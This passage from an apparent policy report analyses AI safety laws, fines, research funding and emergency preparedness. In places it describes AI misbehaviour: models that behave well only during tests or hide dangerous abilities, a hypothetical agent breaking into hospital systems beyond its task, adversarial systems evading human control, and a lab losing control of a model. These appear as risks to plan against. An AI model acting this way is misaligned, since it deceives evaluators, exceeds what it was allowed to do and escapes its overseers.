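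| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European law covers every provider of a general-purpose model, but most need only document the model, explain it to companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

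These laws are largely untested. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August, and the duties in New York's law have not yet taken effect.

The fines can still be compared with what a company might gain by breaking the law. For a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.0025% of that, or 13 minutes of revenue. A fine at Europe's 3% rate would be $1.2 billion.

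Suppose obeying a rule would delay a model by 30 days, and the delay would cost the developer 5% of that month's revenue, or about $167 million. The last column below shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be for the expected penalty to exceed that cost.

| Penalty for a 30-day breach | Maximum | Share of yearly revenue | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | Cannot deter |
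| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.075% | Cannot deter |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order, $10 million a day | $300 million | 0.75% | 56% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 3% | 14% |

The 56% is less demanding than it looks for open sales, because a government would usually notice a company selling a model it had been told to withdraw. Secret use inside the company would be harder to catch. The FRONTIER Act would also make wilful defiance a crime, which might worry executives more than a fine their company can afford.

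A $1 million fine, along with the embarrassment, may be enough to make a large developer publish a plan or file a report, because doing so costs little. It is far too small to make a company hold back a valuable product when its own plan requires it. A prosecutor could allege several violations, and a company caught breaking its plan might lose customers, but the fines and lost business would have to be very large to outweigh the value of releasing the product.

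### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the proposals below by early December. They differ most in who would check a model and what the government would have to do to stop it.

| Proposal | Who checks the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Auditors, and licensed verifiers at the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order |
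| Senate draft | Still in dispute in September | The government blocks the release, and the company can go to court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | The department asks a federal judge for an order |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Release generally waits for a review |
| White House Accord | Internal and external auditors | No legal power |

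Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A verifier that found an imminent risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one, which leaves a lot for the courts to settle.

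Anthropic's draft would make stopping a model harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before stopping a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Going to court first protects companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it also leaves the model running during the case unless the judge acts at once.

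Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to examine whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. A shortage of reviewers could therefore undo much of the bill's effect. An executive order of June 2026 provides for similar access, but only if the developer volunteers it.

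The Senate draft would add a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) gives the terms that Reuters got from Senate aides and others before any text was public. Such a duty can cover a danger that no legislator thought to list. But a company would know only roughly what the law required until a regulator or court applied it, which is also a weakness of negligence law.

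The White House Accord is the least demanding option. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes an agreement that left room for later regulation but relied mostly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. A signatory can ignore it without paying a fine. It may be most useful as evidence that the companies accept outside audits in principle, which would make it awkward for them to oppose compulsory ones.

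The proposals also differ on state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors had SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in mind. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs an AI safety group, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum.

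Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released a new outline that would keep stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

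A federal minimum can be hard to apply because it may be unclear which law is stricter. A state law might require faster incident reports than the federal one but impose smaller fines. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is stricter. A court could compare the laws duty by duty, but companies would then face the mix of rules they want Congress to replace.

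### Paying for safety

Rewards can also change developers' incentives. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel argues that tax credits and preference in government contracts are easier to enact than penalties because nobody has to vote to restrict American companies. These rewards could also help researchers discover the safety practices that later laws would require.

Arbel models the tax credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for research on rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of new drugs. The companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers need the same kind of incentive. He cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, gave it 1% to 2%.

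In the earlier example, a detection method costs $50 million and saves each of five developers $20 million. A 20% credit would cut the cost to $40 million, which is still more than one developer would save. The credit would have to exceed 60% before a single developer gained by paying for the method alone.

Licensing could solve the same problem without public money. Arbel suggests letting a developer patent a safety method but requiring it to license the method to everyone on fair terms. If the other four developers each paid $8 million, the inventor would get back $52 million on its $50 million investment, and each of the others would still be $12 million better off. This works only if the method can be patented and the inventor can tell who is using it, which may be hard when rivals train their models in secret.

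Arbel thinks the most serious objection to subsidies is that safety research is hard to distinguish from ordinary development. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even without any work aimed at safety. He replies that developers already have so much reason to invest in capabilities that diverting a modest safety subsidy to that work would make no sense.

But with a 20% credit, a company could relabel $500 million of existing work as safety research and collect $100 million without changing what it does. Arbel and his co-author propose audits to prevent this, so rewards also require inspectors.

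Arbel would also give buyers a tax credit for using certified systems, perhaps 10% of the price. Foreign developers would then have a reason to seek certification, as foreign appliance makers did when the United States subsidised energy-efficient appliances. Governments could also give priority in contracts to companies that lead on safety. Neither measure would do much to restrain a developer that earned more by moving fast than it lost in sales.

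He also proposes medals and public rankings, but his evidence for these is weaker. A federal programme for workplaces with good safety practices reports injury rates about 50% below the industry average, but safer workplaces are more likely to join. A study of the Baldrige Award for quality found benefits 820 times its costs, but the agency that runs the award commissioned the study, and the award is for quality in general rather than safety specifically.

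A bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. It costs little when they find none, and it draws on people no government could hire. But the payment has to compete with what a criminal would offer for the same flaw, and a model may be unsafe even if no one claims the bounty. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions a House bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, that would help people report and track flaws voluntarily.

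People who look for flaws may also need legal protection. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tries could lose access or face a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues support safe harbours, which are legal promises that outside evaluators who meet certain conditions won't be penalised for their work. These would cost the government almost nothing, but the conditions are hard to write because criminals make the same attempts as researchers and could claim to meet them too.

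A safe harbour for developers is a reward with much greater drawbacks. As introduced, SB 813 would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would remove their reason to look for dangers the certifier had missed. If the certifier's standards were poor, the public could be less safe than under liability alone.

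### Ignorance, paperwork and influence

A government may not know enough to regulate companies whose own researchers don't fully understand their models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, but Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questions whether federal agencies have the necessary expertise.

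Supporters of disclosure rules answer that the rules reduce this ignorance. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence for later ones, and a regulator should write better rules after reading a hundred incident reports. This is a good argument for starting with plans and reports. It is a weaker argument for the power to block a model, because an early mistake could do serious harm, whether the regulator blocks a safe model or allows a dangerous one.

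Audits can also turn into paperwork. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, says legislators must first define what an audit would measure, and he suggests using established standards bodies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That would make audits more consistent, but a standard can only include tests that already exist.

Even a good audit changes little if the company can ignore it, as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act only partly solves this problem. Trahan's summary describes fines for breaking the verification rules and emergency orders for imminent risks, but no orders to fix safeguards that a verifier finds inadequate when the danger isn't imminent. Most useful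 audit findings would probably involve safeguards that are inadequate but pose no imminent danger.

The largest companies may also influence the rules. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has written a bill of its own. A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. Corporate support is a reason to look closely at the details these companies prefer, such as Anthropic's requirement that the government go to a judge first. It doesn't make a rule bad, since a careful developer may want its rivals to bear the same costs.

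An auditor has a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, says his colleagues are still working out how to prevent this. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and have Congress's watchdog report on their independence every year, but developers would still hire them. A regulator could instead assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on the industry.

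These laws mostly don't apply to small companies, because training a model with 10^26 operations is expensive and the revenue thresholds exclude most companies that could afford it. The trade group that Schruers leads estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 in 2025 alone, so it is very weak evidence of what safety rules for a handful of frontier developers would cost.

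As training methods improve, a company may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, which could put the model below the thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to adjust thresholds over time for reasons like this. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds, which would narrow its coverage, but doesn't mention lowering them, so widening coverage might require a new law.

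### Dangers without a test, and incidents already under way

A rule can only require tests that exist. If a model can hide a dangerous ability from every known test, its developer can publish a plan, pass an audit and release it lawfully. A duty of care would help a little, since it could oblige the developer to look harder, but that may not be enough when nobody knows what to look for. Arbel wants an AI equivalent of the car industry's three-point seat belt, but concedes that nobody has invented one yet.

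Rules on developers also do little once an incident has begun. A report alerts officials, and an emergency order can make a company switch off its own copy of a model. But neither can delete copies that thieves or the public have already downloaded, treat victims of a pathogen or restore a hospital's computers.

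## The case for public funding of safety research

Penalties can't make developers use safeguards that haven't been invented. A large fine gives a company a strong reason to look for one, but the company may find nothing, or may keep what it finds from its rivals. Advocates of public funding want governments to pay for the research and publish the results. In the earlier example, no single developer would pay $50 million for the detection method, but a government that funded it would produce $100 million of benefits.

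Much of this knowledge is missing, as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) explains. Researchers still examine large models by trial and error. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but it can't show that a model lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. A model might also behave well only during tests. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues don't expect these problems to disappear as models improve, and they admit that research may not solve them in time.

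Research can also make regulation easier. If researchers find a cheaper version of an expensive safeguard, companies would spend less to comply with a law requiring it and have less reason to oppose that law.

### Funding when legislators won't regulate

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) makes the political case for public funding. Philip Fox, of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, uses "alignment" to mean any research that gives society more control over powerful AI. In March 2025, he thought most voters were paying little attention to AI, so legislators had little to gain from safety rules and much to lose if they seemed to hold back innovation. A research budget places no new duties on companies, and politicians of all parties can support work against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. Countries without frontier developers can also contribute.

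Public concern grew in 2026 after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In October the British government announced more money for its AI Security Institute, which tests models and funds research. So public alarm can lead to research funding as well as legislative bills, although it has not yet done much to fund the equivalent American centre.

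Fox argues that even if a large, serious effort to solve alignment failed, governments would learn something important about how to treat AI. People who expect the research to fail therefore also have a good reason to fund it. But a failure would be hard to interpret, since the problem might be unsolvable, or the funders might have chosen the wrong projects or stopped too early. The lesson would be clearer if funders said beforehand which results would change their minds.

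*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should spend far more. Its authors think there is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that this could begin within ten years. Because governments would need years to hire experts and learn to test models, Winter and Bullock want them to start before they know which rules they will want. The two would avoid rules that slow innovation but accept almost any cost to taxpayers. Their proposals focus more on the government's own ability to understand AI than on grants to scientists, though they would also subsidise independent testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

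They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth many times its cost. That depends on how much the measure achieves if it works. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of success, and success would cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $5 billion. If success would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit is $500 million, half the cost. Their argument is a good reason to tolerate many failed projects, but it doesn't help a government decide which projects to fund.

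### Safety research, defences and company spending

Spending on "AI safety" can mean research on AI itself, such as alignment and testing, or research on defences that protect people whatever a model does, such as secure software and faster detection of disease. Companies' own safety work is a separate category because they choose the topics and decide what to publish.

The British announcement combined the two kinds of public spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £295 million for defences. The £295 million consists of £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical computer systems. Some of this money will pay for running these services rather than for research. Counting the whole £415 million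 as AI safety research would overstate the amount more than threefold.

The distinction also determines who has to cooperate. A safer training method helps only if developers adopt it, but a hospital can install more secure software without asking any AI company. Defences can therefore protect against stolen models, open-weight models and developers in other countries. But Bengio and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually be able to get around defences made by people, and that AI-based defences will work only if researchers first learn to make AI safe.

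Companies sometimes pay for public research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund that the AI Security Institute launched in 2025, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Outside researchers do the work, so this money adds more to public knowledge than the same amount spent on a company's private research.

A company's internal spending is harder to judge. A law could require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety, but they could relabel existing work as safety work to meet the minimum, just as they could to claim a tax credit.

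### What each funding instrument is good for

**Grants** pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. They suit basic research, where nobody can specify the answer in advance and university researchers can't afford to wait for payment. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes several that the Alignment Project chose:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
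- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what the systems should remember or forget.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

The result of any of these projects would be hard to specify in a contract. The drawback of a grant is that the researcher receives it whether or not the work proves useful.

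**Prizes** pay only for success. They suit problems that many people might solve in different ways and whose solutions judges can check. A funder might hide harmful behaviour in a set of models and reward the first team to find all of it. The prize has to compensate teams for the risk of failure. If the work costs $50 million and has a one in four chance of success, a team needs a prize of more than $200 million to expect a profit, and a larger one if a rival might win. A government that paid for the same work with grants would also spend $200 million per success on average, but it would bear the cost of failed attempts itself.

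The greater difficulty with a prize for alignment is deciding who has won. A model that behaves differently when tested could pass the judges' tests and still be dangerous, and a prize would encourage teams to build models that pass, whether or not they are safe.

**Purchase commitments**, which economists call advance market commitments, are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. They suit products that the government can describe but that might otherwise have no customers, such as a medicine for a pathogen that may never spread. They work less well for alignment because nobody can yet specify what a solution must do. Bengio and colleagues recommend prizes and advance market commitments in addition to ordinary grants.

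State institutes suit work that needs permanent staff, secret information or access to models before release. The AI Security Institute says in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models. A university team with a two-year grant would struggle to get that many staff or that kind of access.

But an institute depends on the government that owns it. The American testing centre has had no permanent head for months and has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring it more money. Findings that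 stay secret may still help the government, but other developers and researchers can't use them.

**Free computing power** suits researchers who have good ideas but can't afford to test them on large models. The technology site DIGIT reports that the Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and researchers can't use them to pay salaries. Credits also make researchers depend on companies whose products they may have to criticise.

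### Current budgets

The pound figures below convert to dollars at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' report, about $1.34 to the pound.

| Spending | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year to March 2030, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $80 million a year, plus $161 million |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | $36 million |
| Safeguarded AI, a British research programme | £59 million in total | $79 million in total |
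| US testing centre | | $11 million a year |
| All alignment research worldwide (2025 estimate) | | Under $400 million a year |
| Capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 | | $725 billion |

These amounts can't be added together, because they cover different periods and the institute helps to fund the Alignment Project.

Under DSIT's (2025) plans, the British institute's regular budget falls from £66 million in the year to March 2026 to £60 million a year until 2030, which is only enough to maintain its current work. The extra £120 million would raise the budget to £100 million a year if the government spread it evenly over the last three years of that period.

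The government recently renamed the American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, puts the centre's funding at $10 million of the $55 million that Congress provided for NIST's AI work. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) put it at $11 million and report that the administration has requested $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%.

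In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Representative Obernolte that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to pass a separate law to provide the money.

Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes contribute to the Alignment Project. Fox estimated that all such government institutes spent $100 million a year. He added Stephen McAleese's estimate of $176 million for philanthropy, industry and universities, then a generous margin for error, to reach $400 million. Britain's institute alone accounted for almost $90 million in the year that began the month after Fox's estimate, so other governments were probably spending very little.

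The $725 billion is a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. At that rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of Fox's $400 million in less than five hours and of the American centre's yearly budget in about eight minutes. The public effort is small next to the industry, but this comparison doesn't establish how large it should be, because capital spending goes mostly on data centres and chips, and safety research may need skilled people more than buildings.

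Fox would have the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes give 1% of government research spending to a Global Alignment Fund. He puts their combined GDP at $60 trillion and assumes that governments pay for about a fifth of all research and development. If total research spending averages 3% of GDP, which is within the range he gives, the fund would receive:

$60 trillion × 3% × 20% × 1% = $3.6 billion a year

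That is nine times his estimate of current spending and about 100 times the Alignment Project's first round.

### The call for one-third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues proposed a much larger change in a paper they first circulated in 2023 and published in *Science* the following year. They called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, noting that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They based the one-third figure on a judgement that safety should receive funding comparable to that for making AI more capable, not on the cost of particular projects.

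Their broad definition of safety includes making models reliable in new situations, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, and building defences against misuse. A company could therefore count some work it would do anyway as safety work, since customers also want reliable products.

Britain's public research budget may be about halfway to the target. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The AI Security Institute is due to receive £240 million over the same period, or £360 million if all the new money arrives within those four years. The larger sum would be 18% of the combined £1.96 billion. The true share could be higher, because some UKRI projects also concern safety, or lower, because other departments fund AI too.

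The United States is much further from meeting the proposal, which has been more useful as a benchmark than as a policy. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion to boost the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), about 450 times the testing centre's yearly budget. California's and New York's laws set no minimum for what developers spend on safety.

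### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also helps companies build more powerful models. The Stanford project, for example, mainly aims to make training predictable, but the researchers will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers will have a commercial reason to adopt the method, but dangerous models may also arrive sooner.

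Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has the same difficulty. Part of the programme develops tools for formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software has a stated property in every case. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that ARIA will publish the tools so that AI companies can use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. He argues that better models would in turn make the tools more useful for securing critical systems. But those models might also be better at tasks unrelated to security.

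Whether such research reduces risk depends on how much safer researchers could have made the model in the time lost to an earlier release. Suppose a new method cuts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe from 4% to 3%, but also lets its developer release the model six months sooner. The public would have been safer without the method if researchers would have used those six months to cut the risk to 2%, but safer with it if they would have made little progress.

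This objection is a reason to choose projects carefully, and it applies to some safety research more than to the rest. Better tests for biological weapons knowledge, for example, do little to make a model more useful. Public funders should probably favour such topics anyway, because companies have less commercial reason to pay for them. The hardest cases are methods that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably, since reliability is both a safety goal and something customers pay for.

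### Too few researchers

Funding helps only if qualified people can use it, and the Alignment Project's first round is some evidence that they can. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 projects and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Funding the other 41 at the same average would have cost about £18 million more.

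Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject them, so this doesn't prove that £18 million more would have been well spent. But it makes it unlikely that the field had run out of plausible projects. It doesn't show that there are enough projects for Fox's $3.6 billion a year. At the same average grant, that would fund about 6,000 projects a year, more than seven times the number of applications. Some projects would be larger, and steady funding would attract new people, but training them takes years.

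Companies also compete for the same researchers. Winter and Bullock note that private pay can be many times what governments offer, and that American and European agencies struggle to hire. Britain's institute has nevertheless recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If they already worked on safety there, public funding moved their expertise into government but increased total safety research by less than the hiring figures suggest.

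### Research that arrives too late

Research may also be too slow. When the Alignment Project launched in July 2025, Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, said that progress on alignment was not keeping up with AI development, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The project announced its first grants in February 2026. The institute then promised another round that summer, but its website later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Irregular funding can delay research by a year, even where money and applicants exist.

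ARIA's experience is a stronger example. Safeguarded AI originally aimed to build AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, and ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, after paying for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the non-profit was meant to develop.

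ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now pays mainly for defences. It invites teams to use AI to write critical software and prove that it is secure. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. This schedule suits a fast-moving field but wouldn't suit a theoretical problem that might take five years. The proofs also depend on assumptions about what an attacker can do.

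Dalrymple's decision has a wider lesson for grants. If AI systems can do more of the research themselves, a grant that pays people to write code or run routine experiments loses value, because the same work will soon be much cheaper. Computing power and ways of checking the results become more valuable. Machine-checked proofs are attractive because a faulty proof is less likely to pass the checker than faulty code is to pass a few tests. Many alignment questions have no such check, however, and an AI system might produce thousands of plausible papers on them that people would have to read, so automation could increase the need for expert researchers in those areas.

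Faster AI progress can also help a cautious funder that can cancel funding quickly. ARIA could do so because its managers had the authority to change direction. A funder that commits all its money for five years can't, but researchers are less likely to leave a secure company job for a grant that might be cancelled after three months.

### Published methods that nobody uses

A grant can produce a safeguard, but it doesn't oblige any developer to use it. Suppose a government paid for the $50 million detection method and published it. Using the method would cost each developer $5 million in delays and prevent $20 million of expected harm. If courts made developers pay for all the harm, every one of them would use it. If a developer bore only a tenth of the harm, using the method would save it $2 million and cost it $5 million, so it wouldn't use it. With five such developers, the public would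 have spent $50 million on a method that none of them used.

Winter and Bullock suggest that companies should have to meet security standards to receive federal grants and contracts. Governments could also require recipients to use a new safety method, but this would have little effect on developers that could do without the money. A law could require all developers to use the method, and a successful research programme would at least give legislators a specific method to require.

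Defence research needs users as well. ARIA's teams may produce a firewall with a proof that it blocks certain attacks, but it will protect a water company only after the company installs it.

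## The case for emergency preparedness and resilience

Even a developer that obeys every rule and uses every published safeguard may release a model that causes a disaster. Emergency preparedness limits the harm when prevention fails, and much of it works whatever the cause. A hospital with its own generators can keep patients alive whether a terrorist, a faulty AI agent or a storm has cut the power.

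Supervising developers will also get harder as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing power in 2020 to train GPT-3, an early language model. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that can watch a handful of frontier developers would struggle to watch everyone who may eventually be able to match their current models.

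Preparedness also burdens developers less than most regulation does. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes this case to an American administration wary of restricting AI. It recommends that the government learn to spot new dangers, change its policies quickly and respond well to incidents, so that it doesn't have to impose sweeping rules in advance. Developers would benefit too, because a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades.

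This argument is strongest for measures that don't involve developers, such as generators and stocks of food and medicine. It is weaker for early detection, because officials can't spot a dangerous model early unless they know what is happening inside the company. CNAS itself wants a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and those measures would regulate developers.

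### An incident in five stages

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains its customers' software. After an update one Friday evening, some copies of the agent start breaking into computers that nobody asked them to maintain. By Sunday, hospital booking systems in three states have failed.

The first stage is detection. The developer's staff would probably notice the problem before anyone else, but the government might not hear about it for days. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how the American government would cope with such threats. Under the executive order then in force, developers of powerful models had to report the results of safety tests, but not worrying abilities that staff noticed outside formal tests. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI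 emergencies, and government inspectors based inside the companies, as at nuclear plants.

More reporting won't help much if nobody knows which warning signs matter. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs would be best. People can also run and modify open-weight models with little oversight. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and a set of criteria, improve the tests, and track large computing resources.

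Next, someone has to decide that the incident is an emergency. An official who hears about the agents on Saturday might mistake the incident for an ordinary software fault. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Wasil and colleagues add that a junior official might not know whom to tell, and that a senior one might not see the danger. Their example is a model that becomes very good at AI research, which sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't considered how fast such a model might improve its successors.

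Much of the remedy is cheap: written triggers, lists of people to call, a clear lead agency and regular drills. CNAS would have the federal testing centre at NIST take the lead on AI risks, but the centre would need much more money and a permanent head to do the job.

Containment would start with the developer, which can restrict or switch off the agent on its own servers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives a minor precedent from February 2024, when Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people. Cloud companies could also suspend machines running stray copies.

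If companies refused or moved too slowly, the government would need legal authority to act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models about a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign buyers, so they would be an awkward way to stop an agent that was disrupting American hospitals.

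The fourth stage is restoring services. The hospitals would have to make sure the agent was gone before reconnecting their systems, or the incident could start again. They would also need another way to do the agent's work, such as an older version of the software or staff who still know how to do it by hand. RAND's containment advice is mostly for developers, who should prepare fast, flexible measures. The hospitals can't use those measures, so they need their own plans.

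Finally, people have to learn from the incident. CNAS recommends a permanent process for reviewing incidents, and Zhang and colleagues favour "blameless" investigations, which look for causes rather than culprits so that staff will speak honestly. Such investigations may conflict with liability, because an engineer who explains a mistake could be giving evidence for a lawsuit against the company. A government that wanted both lawsuits and honest investigations would have to decide which testimony courts could use.

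### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that containment should depend on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental loss of control, the system doesn't resist them. For example, several trading agents might react to each other too fast for anyone to follow, and separating them ends the problem. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices collapse, because they act without waiting for permission and are easy to reset.

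An adversarial AI system tries to evade control, so it may adapt to what responders do. For such systems, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each needing approval from a higher level of government than the last. Officials would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

He sorts measures for both cases into three classes by how much they disrupt everyone else. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next restrict shared infrastructure, such as networks or groups of data centres. The most severe shut down infrastructure on a huge scale, which could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. He would reserve these for when humanity was about to lose control of its future.

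A stock exchange can use automatic circuit breakers because it knows how far prices have fallen. There is no agreed measure of a loss of control of an AI system, so an automatic breaker might trip during a harmless fault or fail to trip in a real emergency. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection and verification. Yet he says the most severe measures require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and he doubts that officials could reach it quickly.

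### Stolen and published models

Wasil and colleagues test the American government against three invented scenarios:

- A developer uses a new model to speed up its own AI research about tenfold. Its safety staff ask for a pause, the leadership refuses for fear of less careful rivals, and the company loses control of the model.
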